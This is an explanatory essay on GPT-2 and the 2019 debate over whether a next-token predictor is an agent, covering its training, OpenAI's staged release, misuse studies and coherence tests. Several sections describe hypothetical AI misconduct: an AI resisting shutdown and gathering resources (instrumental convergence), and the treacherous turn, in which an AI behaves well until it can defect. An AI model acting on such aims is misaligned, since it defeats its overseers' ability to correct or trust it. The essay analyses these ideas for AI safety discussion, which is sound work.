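# GPT-2 and the 2019 debate over whether a language model that predicts text is an agent

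## What GPT-2 was, and what "agent" meant in 2019

On 14 February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that assigns probabilities to text. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of a web page from the words before it. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs on many subjects. It could also translate a little and answer some questions, which nobody had set out to teach it. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. On LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed the risks of advanced AI for about a decade, the announcement also started an argument about whether a system like this is an agent, meaning something that acts to bring about an outcome. Much of the existing case for worrying about AI concerned systems with aims, which might hide those aims from people for as long as hiding them was useful. GPT-2 was strikingly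 general but had no obvious aims, so it was unclear how much of that case applied to it.

### The model

The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), puts the size of GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that determine what a neural network computes. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained four models of the same design, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, and kept the name GPT-2 for the largest. (OpenAI later corrected the three smaller figures to 124, 355 and 774 million, so both sets turn up in discussions of the same models.)

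GPT-2 is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers in each list and 48 layers. Each layer updates the list for each piece with information from earlier pieces, in proportions that depend on the text, so the list for "she" can include information about a name forty words back.

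GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 of them. To build it, Radford and colleagues started from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merged sequences that often occur together. A common word therefore tends to be a single token, an unusual surname takes several, and any string can be encoded.

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2 on web pages that people had found worth reading, so it used Reddit as a rough filter. It followed every outbound link that had earned at least 3 karma (Reddit's score of approval), 45 million links in all. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and links from after December 2017, and cleaning up the rest, it had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

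Training treats the probability of a whole text as a product of smaller probabilities, one for each token given everything before it. Making the real text as probable as possible then comes to the same thing as minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the network assigned to the actual token, and the sum runs over the positions in the training text. The minus sign keeps the loss from being negative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in a direction that lowers $L$.

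The formula does not include anything that happens after someone reads the text. A model scores well by matching how often people write each continuation, whether or not the continuation is true or useful. Its predictions also don't change the training text. Whatever probabilities it gives at one position, the next token in its input is the one the human author wrote. A commenter in *Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong thread, argued that because predictions do not affect which cases come next, training would penalise any tendency to try to secure future uses.

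Writing text with the finished model is a loop:

1. A person types a prompt, the text to continue, and the software splits it into tokens.
2. The network processes the tokens and outputs 50,257 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. The same text yields the same probabilities every time.
3. A short routine outside the network picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw.
4. The software appends that token to the text and goes back to step 2, until the text reaches some chosen length.

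The picking routine has its own settings. For the published samples, OpenAI limited the draw to the most probable tokens, which is called top-k sampling. Radford and colleagues sampled from the top two tokens for summaries and always took the most probable token for translation. A commenter on *Implications of GPT-2* pointed out that if the routine always took any token with a probability above one half, a list that began with four numbers would never end, because another comma is always likelier than not. So some of the apparent purpose or aimlessness in GPT-2's prose comes from the picking routine, a few lines of code that are not part of the network.

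GPT-2's parameters do not change while it generates text. It learns nothing from its users and keeps nothing from one text to the next. It can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, very roughly 800 words of English, so it loses access to the beginning of a longer text. The network could recompute anything it used to predict a token from the text within that limit. If GPT-2 had a plan that spanned several tokens, it would have to reconstruct the plan from the text and the parameters at every step. This is possible, since the same parameters would produce the same plan from the same cues, but it is very different from how a person holds on to an intention.

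### Agents and consequentialists

Writers in 2019 had a fairly definite picture of an agent, which they took from decision theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in that theory, starts from the standard version: the agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The ideal case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI spreads its belief over every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses actions with high expected reward, future reward included. Stripped down, the choice is

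$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where $a$ runs over the available actions and $o$ over the possible outcomes. $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the agent gives to an outcome if it takes that action, $U(o)$ is how highly the outcome ranks, and $a^*$ is the action the agent takes.

People on LessWrong called a system that works this way a consequentialist, without the moral meaning the word has in ethics. GPT-2 computes something like a $P$ over next tokens, but nothing in its design corresponds to $U$. One commenter in *Implications of GPT-2* drew the distinction slightly differently, saying that a utility maximiser picks actions by their predicted utility, whereas training a network only adjusts weights for a better score, with no model of the world anywhere in the process. Someone objected that the weights might well contain an implicit model of the world, and the point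 was conceded in a later reply. That concession seems right. If GPT-2 is not an agent, then, the reason must be that it does not rank what it represents and act on the ranking, rather than that it represents nothing about the world.

People's working examples of agents came from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. *Predictors as Agents*, another post from the same circle, contrasts classifiers and language models, which passively model how outputs relate to inputs, with AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which optimise and plan. The post then argues that a pure predictor could still end up behaving like an agent, though its author later withdrew that argument. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores possible continuations and favours the moves that lead to good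 positions, which is close to the formula above.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, is the more instructive comparison because it did no such look-ahead. Much like GPT-2, it used a network with fixed weights, which took in the state of the game and output probabilities over possible moves, and a routine that drew one at random according to those probabilities. So neither fixed weights nor random draws can exclude GPT-2 from the category. The two systems differ in what their training rewarded. OpenAI Five was trained over a huge number of games to make moves that led to good results later, up to the win or the loss, whereas GPT-2 was trained to match the next token in text that somebody had already finished.

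One participant in the comments on *Two small experiments on GPT-2* thought that planning was not enough. They argued that a language model would not go after resources because it is not "a consequentialist that models itself and its environment". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, looks ahead and scores positions, but its only options are to move a piece to a square, so no amount of computing power would lead it to take over anything. Similarly, a language model's options all have the form "this word comes next". After being corrected on how Deep Blue searches, the commenter admitted to being unsure whether it is a consequentialist. Even AIXI fails this stricter test, because its mathematics places the agent outside the environment, where nothing can damage it. The commenter repeated the old observation that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head.

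The proponent of the opposing view in that thread argued that a system that can answer complicated technical questions can evidently use resources to further its goal of answering them, and so is probably a consequentialist with a model of itself and its surroundings. Someone replied that by this reasoning a pocket calculator has the goal of doing arithmetic. That reply works against the general inference from skill to goals, but it is weaker against the particular case of open research questions, because they have no known recipe as multiplication does. The defender of language models identified what was probably the main point of disagreement, which was whether a system with no grasp of itself as part of the world could answer such questions correctly at all. Nobody in 2019 could test that on GPT-2, because it was nowhere near answering them.

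Two established terms, "oracle" and "tool", also described systems that are not agents, or that their designers hope are not. An oracle is meant only to answer questions and take no other action. A tool works out results or options and leaves a person to decide what to do with them, as route-planning software does. GPT-2 does not fit either term very well. People want true answers from an oracle, but GPT-2's training favours the answer that somebody would probably have written. Like a tool, GPT-2 does nothing until someone runs it, but unlike most tools, it may produce a speech or a threat in a character's voice.

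### Why the answer mattered

The worry about agents rests on an argument about the means they would use to reach their goals. In the standard example, a system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It has similar reasons to gather money and machinery and to stop anyone from changing its aim. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show tendencies of this kind unless their designers deliberately counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the name instrumental convergence for the general thesis that intelligent enough agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, now usually called instrumental goals. Omohundro claimed that advanced systems "of any design" would show these tendencies,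 but his argument starts from systems that seek goals. The commenter in *Two small experiments on GPT-2* pointed to this gap and held that Omohundro's conclusions apply only to consequentialists.

The treacherous turn, which Bostrom named in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adds deception. An AI with aims of its own behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being shut down or retrained, and defects once it is strong enough to get away with it. Its good behaviour in testing is therefore very little evidence of how it will behave later. But the scenario requires an aim that extends over time, since the AI has to give up something now for a later outcome. A system that only predicts the next token of human writing gains nothing by waiting. As one participant in *Implications of GPT-2* put it, GPT-2 "has no preference for being invoked".

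Later writers also treated the danger as dependent on a system's aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI systems that scheme against their developers, traces the motive to "beyond-episode goals", which extend past the period of activity that training scores. He adds that most discussion of AI alignment assumes goal-directed systems in some way. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on an agent whose desires are drawn at random, so it also assumes an agent with desires. A system that isn't an agent would not pose the particular danger of waiting for its chance to act, but it could still cause harm. People can misuse a text generator that has no aims, and one commenter in *Two small experiments on GPT-2* who doubted the takeover story granted that a far stronger GPT-2 might produce dangerous information by accident.

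### Four questions inside one

The 2019 threads tended to treat "is it an agent?" as a single question, but it combines several claims that need separate answers, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The discussion under *Two small experiments on GPT-2* moves between such claims. Commenters first discuss whether OpenAI's research does more harm than good, and the idea of asking a stronger model for ideas on AI safety. They then discuss whether a language model would convert the world into computing hardware in order to answer a question, which is about the model's goals. Soon someone argues that a good enough answerer must be able to model the external world, which is about what the model represents. Another commenter wonders, half-jokingly, about prompting the model with the AI-box experiment, a game in which a person playing an AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into letting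 it out. The same commenter suggests that the training process might scheme even if the finished model doesn't.

Neither GPT-2's training loss nor the fact that its behaviour maximises some utility function shows that it has goals. OpenAI called predicting the next word a "simple goal", but the loss compares a prediction with the token that really came next, and there is no such token when GPT-2 is writing something new. A commenter in *Implications of GPT-2* similarly noted that the loss function is undefined after training. Training might still produce an inner optimiser, a search process in the weights with its own objective, but that takes a further argument. As for utility functions, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any behaviour maximises one, so finding one that fits doesn't show that the behaviour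 is goal-directed. For GPT-2, such a function could give 1 to precisely the outputs it produces and 0 to all others. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputed Shah's wider conclusion about advanced AI but defined goal-directed behaviour more strictly, as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". By that standard, a system with a goal should find a new route to the same outcome when someone blocks the old one.

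GPT-2 could represent people's goals without having any of its own, much as a biographer can follow a general's reasoning without sharing his aims. Most of its training text came from people who wanted something, and predicting the next line of a negotiation is easier with some representation of what each side wants. The commenter who invoked Deep Blue granted that a language model might even represent itself and its surroundings, but argued that this would be harmless as long as nothing connected the representation to a choice among actions.

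GPT-2 continues whatever text it is given, so a prompt that opens with a schemer's speech is likely to produce more scheming. If the continuation were good enough and someone carried out what it proposed, the effects might be much the same as if the model were an agent that had planned them. But the prompt would not change the model's weights, and the model would keep writing as the schemer only while some of the schemer's text remained within the 1,024 tokens it can take in.

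*Can further training make GPT-2 an agent?* Fine-tuning, which is additional training on narrower data or with a reward, changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later text. The developer can also replace $L$ with a score that depends on what a reader thinks of a whole finished passage. Each token then earns credit for what it leads to, and the model's training begins to resemble that of OpenAI Five.

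## The staged release and the dangers OpenAI named

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published a paper, some code for generating text and the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. The announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger models. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release", meaning the gradual publication of a family of models, in an update in May.

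*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, gives the order of events. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and sampling code |
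| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, the updated report |

From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest models privately with outside partners. In deciding when to release the next size, it considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text out of the model and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. By August the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, and by November other groups had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, by then more to set a precedent than to restrict access to GPT-2. It argued that developers of future systems would benefit from one complete test case.

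### The harms on OpenAI's list

In February OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It said there could be others it could not yet foresee. The underlying worry was that a good text generator would let disinformation campaigns, which already paid people to write, produce far more for the same money.

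Every item on the list depends on a person wanting the text for something, not on GPT-2 wanting anything. Solaiman and colleagues made this explicit when they sorted the possible culprits into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was programmers who could build a spam tool, and the highest was well-funded groups with a long-term agenda, such as state-backed ones. A treacherous turn requires the AI to have a long-term agenda, but OpenAI's account attributed one only to people.

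OpenAI was also concerned about biased language, which a careless user could spread without meaning to. Solaiman and colleagues checked for it by reading at least 100 continuations of each test prompt. GPT-2 tended to make "the criminal" a man and to continue "God is" with Christian text. These associations come from patterns in what people had written online, so they are no more evidence that GPT-2 has an aim than the spam is.

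In one passage, the February post looks beyond GPT-2 and quotes OpenAI's charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce the company's publishing. The post suggests that GPT-2 might be an early example. The charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, so a reader could reasonably connect the passage to the larger fears about AI. But OpenAI's comparison was with biotechnology and computer security, fields where a publication is dangerous because of what people might do with it.

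### What the nine months measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with OpenAI through Cornell University, tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In their first tests, each of the three largest versions of GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs 20 times, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to real articles. In August OpenAI cited a cohort in which 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for genuine ones. Because people selected the model's best outputs, the tests reasonably approximate how a propaganda office might use GPT-2, but they are weaker evidence about mass-produced spam.

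A follow-up study in October used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 1 and 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the full model got more perfect ratings (19 against 14).

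OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. That is reasonable for the final step, but the step before it brought a larger gain, and by October the 774-million-parameter model had already been public for two months. The follow-up also used a single news topic and compared the models only with one another, so the 6.91 score doesn't measure how close GPT-2 came to a journalist. The readers' written comments are more revealing. One reader rejected a story because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but many others noticed errors and explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author might not be human.

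Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied a narrower danger, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned four copies, each on a different kind of writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist or anarchist. They generated about 50 passages from each copy, always starting with the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. Since nobody has a good way to score ideology, they compared the most distinctive words in each set and tested whether an algorithm that groups texts by topic would separate the sets. The algorithm separated them fairly cleanly, and each copy's output used the vocabulary of its sources.

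This shows that GPT-2 could imitate such writing, but the researchers did not test whether the results would recruit anybody. At one point the white supremacist copy produced several lines arguing against Christianity before returning to its usual theme. The researchers traced this to a manifesto in the training data whose author sets out his opponents' arguments to rebut them. A writer committed to the cause would be unlikely to lose track of which side he was on, but training a model to continue manifestos doesn't particularly favor keeping to one side, because the manifestos contain both.

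To detect generated text, Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple classifier based only on the frequencies of words and word pairs. On an even mix of real and generated text, where guessing gets 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 chose only from its 40 most probable tokens, these figures rose to 97% and 93%, because that restriction makes the prose more uniform. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy to 76%. The best detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing text, and it was about 95% accurate on the largest model.

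OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because most text online in 2019 came from people. Suppose that 100 posts in 10,000 are synthetic and that the detector errs 5% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the synthetic posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts are genuine. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

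The company also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who did not understand the technology well, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do so. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and said they knew of several governments that had experimented with language models. The finding of minimal misuse is therefore decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about the groups best able to exploit GPT-2. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers were also co-authors of OpenAI's report, which doesn't make their numbers wrong but does make their evaluation less independent than the word "partners" might suggest.

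### Hype, closed science and the replicators

AI researchers were divided, as Mitchell (2019) described in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* Some people praised OpenAI for its thoughtfulness. Others called the announcement a publicity stunt and said that GPT-2 was no more dangerous than earlier language models whose details were already public. Critics also complained that OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, but nobody could check the published results without the weights and the data. Many people found it ironic that a company named OpenAI was withholding its full model.

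The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell prompted the 774-million-parameter model with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After a few attempts, it produced a fluent paragraph of medical misinformation with links to real but irrelevant papers. She wrote that she began to see why OpenAI had hesitated.

John Schulman, who co-led OpenAI's reinforcement learning group, answered the charge that OpenAI was not open on the podcast Manifold. Despite the name, he said, "we never pledged to publish everything". OpenAI released its work by default but would make exceptions for methods that somebody could use dangerously. A host asked whether money was another motive for secrecy. Schulman replied that OpenAI had never patented anything, but he would not rule out licensing something later.

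The partnerships partly addressed the complaint that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results. Under the template agreement, an outside group could study the withheld models but had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. The group also needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partnerships gave a few chosen groups access on OpenAI's terms, but the critics had wanted anyone to be able to test the claims.

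Replication put more pressure on the policy than criticism did. OpenAI had conceded from the start that other groups could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had succeeded. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his own version, then changed his mind after talking with researchers. He explained the decision in June in an essay titled *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a replication of the full model, which they had trained with research credits on Google's cloud service. Their post was titled *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*.

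Leahy's restraint therefore didn't keep a model of this size private for long. A norm of withholding models works only if everyone cooperates, and the Brown students disagreed with it on principle. They argued that publishing the model was the best defence against misuse, because a language model can be adapted to recognise machine-written text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called Grover at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had made a similar case. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a generator also enables the misuse. Their own experiments weakened the students' argument further, because RoBERTa was consistently better at spotting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 of equal size. Defenders did need samples of GPT-2's output, but OpenAI had published those in May. The students still had a point about fine-tuned versions, which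 nobody outside OpenAI could study thoroughly without the weights.

Some other developers also took voluntary precautions. The Grover team initially held back its largest models, and the software company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own. Salesforce published its large model, CTRL, with an analysis of the social implications. It is hard to say whether OpenAI's example caused any of this, but OpenAI took it as a sign that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible".

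### A dangerous tool and a dangerous mind

The press mostly summarised this as an AI "too dangerous to release", and Mitchell called one such headline "overwrought". OpenAI had cited "concerns about malicious applications", meaning harm done by people using the model. The headline makes the AI itself sound dangerous, and "release" suggests letting it out of a cage, when OpenAI meant uploading a file. In November The Next Web was still calling GPT-2 "scary" and "spooky", although by then it was partly making fun of OpenAI.

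Careful writers could also mix the two fears. Mitchell discusses OpenAI's decision under the heading "Summoning the demon", Elon Musk's phrase for building humanlike AI, and goes on to fake news and student essays. She also quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who joked that an AI that can't work out what "it" refers to is unlikely to take over the world. The joke is a fair reply to someone who fears a scheming machine, but not to someone who fears a flood of spam, because a spammer can use text from a model that gets its pronouns wrong.

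People on LessWrong took the danger of a scheming machine seriously, but some commenters distinguished it from the dangers of a language model. When one joked about an AI turning the world into computing hardware, another asked which part of a language model's code was supposed to do that. Someone then suggested that most of the danger lies in working out a harmful plan, and that carrying it out is only a small further step. The reply was that people worked out how to destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons decades ago, and nobody has yet done it.

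The nuclear example shows that making a plan is different from carrying it out. It is less reassuring than it seems, because far more people can send an email than can launch a nuclear war. For the harms OpenAI listed, the step from text to action is small, and a person takes it. An agent would be a different problem because it could take that step without anyone deciding to.

Commenters in the same discussion also argued about whether OpenAI should have been doing this research. One could not see how GPT-2 served a mission of preventing an AI catastrophe, since general progress in AI seemed likely to bring the catastrophe closer. Another gave the usual defence, which was that most AI researchers will work on AI somewhere, and many would leave a laboratory that did only safety work. On this view, it may be better to have them at a few organisations that at least aim for safety, where coordination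 is easier. The same commenter noted that people who worried about AI disagreed over whether OpenAI was doing good overall, and didn't claim to settle the question.

A third participant argued that GPT-2 is neutral or good, because it might help solve alignment if researchers can improve it radically, and it doesn't matter for AGI if they can't. This leaves out the case that worried the first commenter, in which the improved model helps people build dangerous systems faster than it helps them make those systems safe.

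Withholding the weights did little about that worry either way, because other laboratories mainly needed to know that a simple method kept improving with size, and OpenAI had put that in the paper. The result affected OpenAI too. Schulman told Manifold that GPT-2 had "increased our love of scaling things up". OpenAI had written in its February post that nobody could control research on these techniques without slowing AI as a whole, and it was not proposing to do that. The staged release was a policy about misuse and did not include the limits on the pace of AI that some people wanted.

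### Later verdicts

Researchers who later assessed the staged release mostly accepted the method but asked who should run it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, describes the delay as an attempt to buy time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt. It recommends audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. A neutral board would have addressed this problem, which was the main weakness of the Cornell and Middlebury arrangement. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the GPT-2 release caused debate but that some researchers still recommended the approach. As a cautionary example, it cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability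 AI first offered through a hosted service in 2022 and whose weights leaked 12 days later.

By 2025 OpenAI's leaders were more critical of their own record. In February, Willison (2025) quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights. Altman was answering a general question and did not mention GPT-2. OpenAI discussed GPT-2 in a statement of its safety philosophy, which appeared by early March and which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it made sense to practise on existing systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", and it gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which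 means releasing each system and using what happens to make the next one safer.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected strongly and accused the company of "rewriting history", as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release had itself been incremental, that OpenAI had shared what it learned at each stage, and that security experts had appreciated the caution. He was defending his own work, since he had co-authored both the May update and the 2019 report. But the record from May onwards fits his description well, with four models in order of size and findings published along the way. The February decision on its own fits OpenAI's later description better, because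 the company had withheld the model without saying when or whether it would release it.

It is harder to judge whether the caution was disproportionate. Mowshowitz warned against concluding that OpenAI had been stupid just because it ended up looking silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. The evidence from 2019 illustrates his point.

The nine months without visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare, and the forum monitoring could not show which.

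The 2025 statement's explanation of why OpenAI was cautious is less well supported. In 2019 OpenAI justified the caution by citing fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, all of which people could have attempted with GPT-2 that year. The passage about the charter partly supports the idea that the caution was a rehearsal for AGI, but that was a secondary reason. Describing the whole decision as practice for AGI repeats the headline writers' confusion, since it judges a precaution against human misuse by how little GPT-2 resembled a powerful mind.

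## Whether GPT-2 was coherent enough to have aims

Some people thought it was barely worth asking whether GPT-2 had goals, because it could not keep a story consistent for a page. Following a plan requires consistency from one step to the next, and a system that loses track of how many horns an animal has seems unlikely to keep track of a plan to deceive its developers.

For the best known of OpenAI's samples, someone at OpenAI wrote two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story. The blog post *GPT-2* (2019) reprints the whole text, which took OpenAI ten tries to get. A lot of it holds together. GPT-2 introduced a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez, who is still being quoted at the end, and the last paragraph returns to the unicorns' good English. But in GPT-2's first sentence the animals are named after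 "their distinctive horn", and in its second they are "four-horned". Later the story suggests that unicorns arose when a human met a unicorn, which would require unicorns to exist already.

GPT-2 gave the animal a single horn and then, a few words later, four. The first description was still available when it produced the second, so the mistake was not caused by running out of memory. Its representation of the animal was apparently too weak to make "four" a very improbable next word. Once the word was in the text, GPT-2 could not go back and delete it the way a person drafting a story would.

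Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, pointed out that many readers never notice when GPT-2's text is incoherent. OpenAI's samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In one, scientists reconstruct John F. Kennedy's brain from a sample taken near his upper chest. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances looked for flaws and found none. Constantin found nothing wrong with a sample about video games, a subject that bores her. She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, but only "against humans on autopilot".

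Constantin connected this to what the economist Robin Hanson calls babbling, talk that follows the usual associations between words without an underlying structure of ideas. She thought a lot of human conversation works this way. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most of them could not solve a simple maths problem. Several commenters said they could tell how clever someone was from casual conversation, and she granted that her experience might be less universal than she had assumed. Her argument still weakens one reason for seeing a mind in GPT-2, because if people can talk fluently without reasoning much, fluent text is poor evidence that its producer can plan.

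### Keeping track of trophies and polar bears

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 more directly in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He acknowledged that its sentences were almost always grammatical, that it usually stuck to its topic and characters, and that it handled typos well. He then gave it short texts that a reader can finish only by keeping track of something.

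| Prompt, partly paraphrased | GPT-2's continuation |
|---|---|
| "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another"; in all, there are | "five trophies" |
| "I have four plates and put one cookie on each"; in all, there are | "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" |
| A is bigger than B, which is bigger than C; so A is bigger than | "B" |
| Everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives there; so he | "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight" |
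| "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" | "English" |

Some of these failures are worse than others. Plenty of people from Hamburg speak English, and the ghost would be a good twist in a short story, which GPT-2 might reasonably have been continuing. "A is bigger than B" is true, though it only repeats a premise. The trophy and cookie totals are harder to excuse, since hardly anyone who set up those sums would give those answers.

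Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed GPT-2's failure on the trophy problem to a quirk of numbers. Marcus replied with prompts about animals and objects, where the right answer was a word already in the prompt, and GPT-2 still failed more often than not. Its answers also changed between trials. When prompted for the language a man from Delphi most likely spoke, it gave Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". On a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019, GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time.

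Douglas Summers-Stay reported a related weakness in *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a LessWrong post that mostly defends the model. He cited a test that compares the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to whole sentences, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. A model that reliably understands air conditioners should assign a higher probability to "People need to use their air conditioner on a hot day" than to the same sentence with "lovely" in place of "hot". If "need" becomes "don't need", the order should reverse. GPT-2 did worse than chance on problems like this. Summers-Stay argued that GPT-2 links polar bears to the Arctic but barely distinguishes "found in" from "not found in", and that it mostly writes the positive version because people do. That could explain why GPT-2 usually produced true sentences but failed when a negation mattered.

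GPT-2 also did not keep its claims consistent. Some prompts led it to treat Barack Obama as the current president and others Donald Trump, because its training text covered several years. This inconsistency matters more than its poor arithmetic to the question of whether it had aims, because a system can scheme without being good at arithmetic, but it needs a fairly stable view of who is in charge and what they are likely to do.

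Still, incoherent prose doesn't prove that a system has no aims. A mouse has aims but can't write, and AlphaZero plans very well in chess without producing a sentence. The argument from incoherence is stronger against GPT-2 because it would have had to recover any plan from the text it was writing, the same text in which it contradicted itself about how many horns the unicorns had.

### Whether prediction could ever be enough

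OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word "would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus called this fundamentally misguided, arguing that people understand sentences they did not predict, as Shakespeare's audience did when a sonnet compared someone to a summer's day. He held that comprehension means working out what has happened, and that prediction is only one component of it.

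The sonnet shows that a listener can understand without predicting, which doesn't contradict Sutskever's claim that a system could not predict perfectly without understanding. A system has to do something equivalent to counting the trophies to predict their number reliably. Marcus's better argument was empirical. GPT-2 had enormous amounts of data and almost no built-in knowledge of language, objects or causes, and it still couldn't count to three. He took this as evidence against the empiricist view, which he associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. He thought it was time to invest in other approaches.

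The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander looked at similar failures and was much more impressed. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, published on 18 February 2019, four days after OpenAI's announcement, he called the brain "a prediction machine". On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and builds a model of the world because doing so improves its predictions. Someone who hears chirping, for example, can predict more if they have the concept of a bird. Alexander argued that GPT-2 had likewise learned something about the Civil War because this helped it predict essays about the war.

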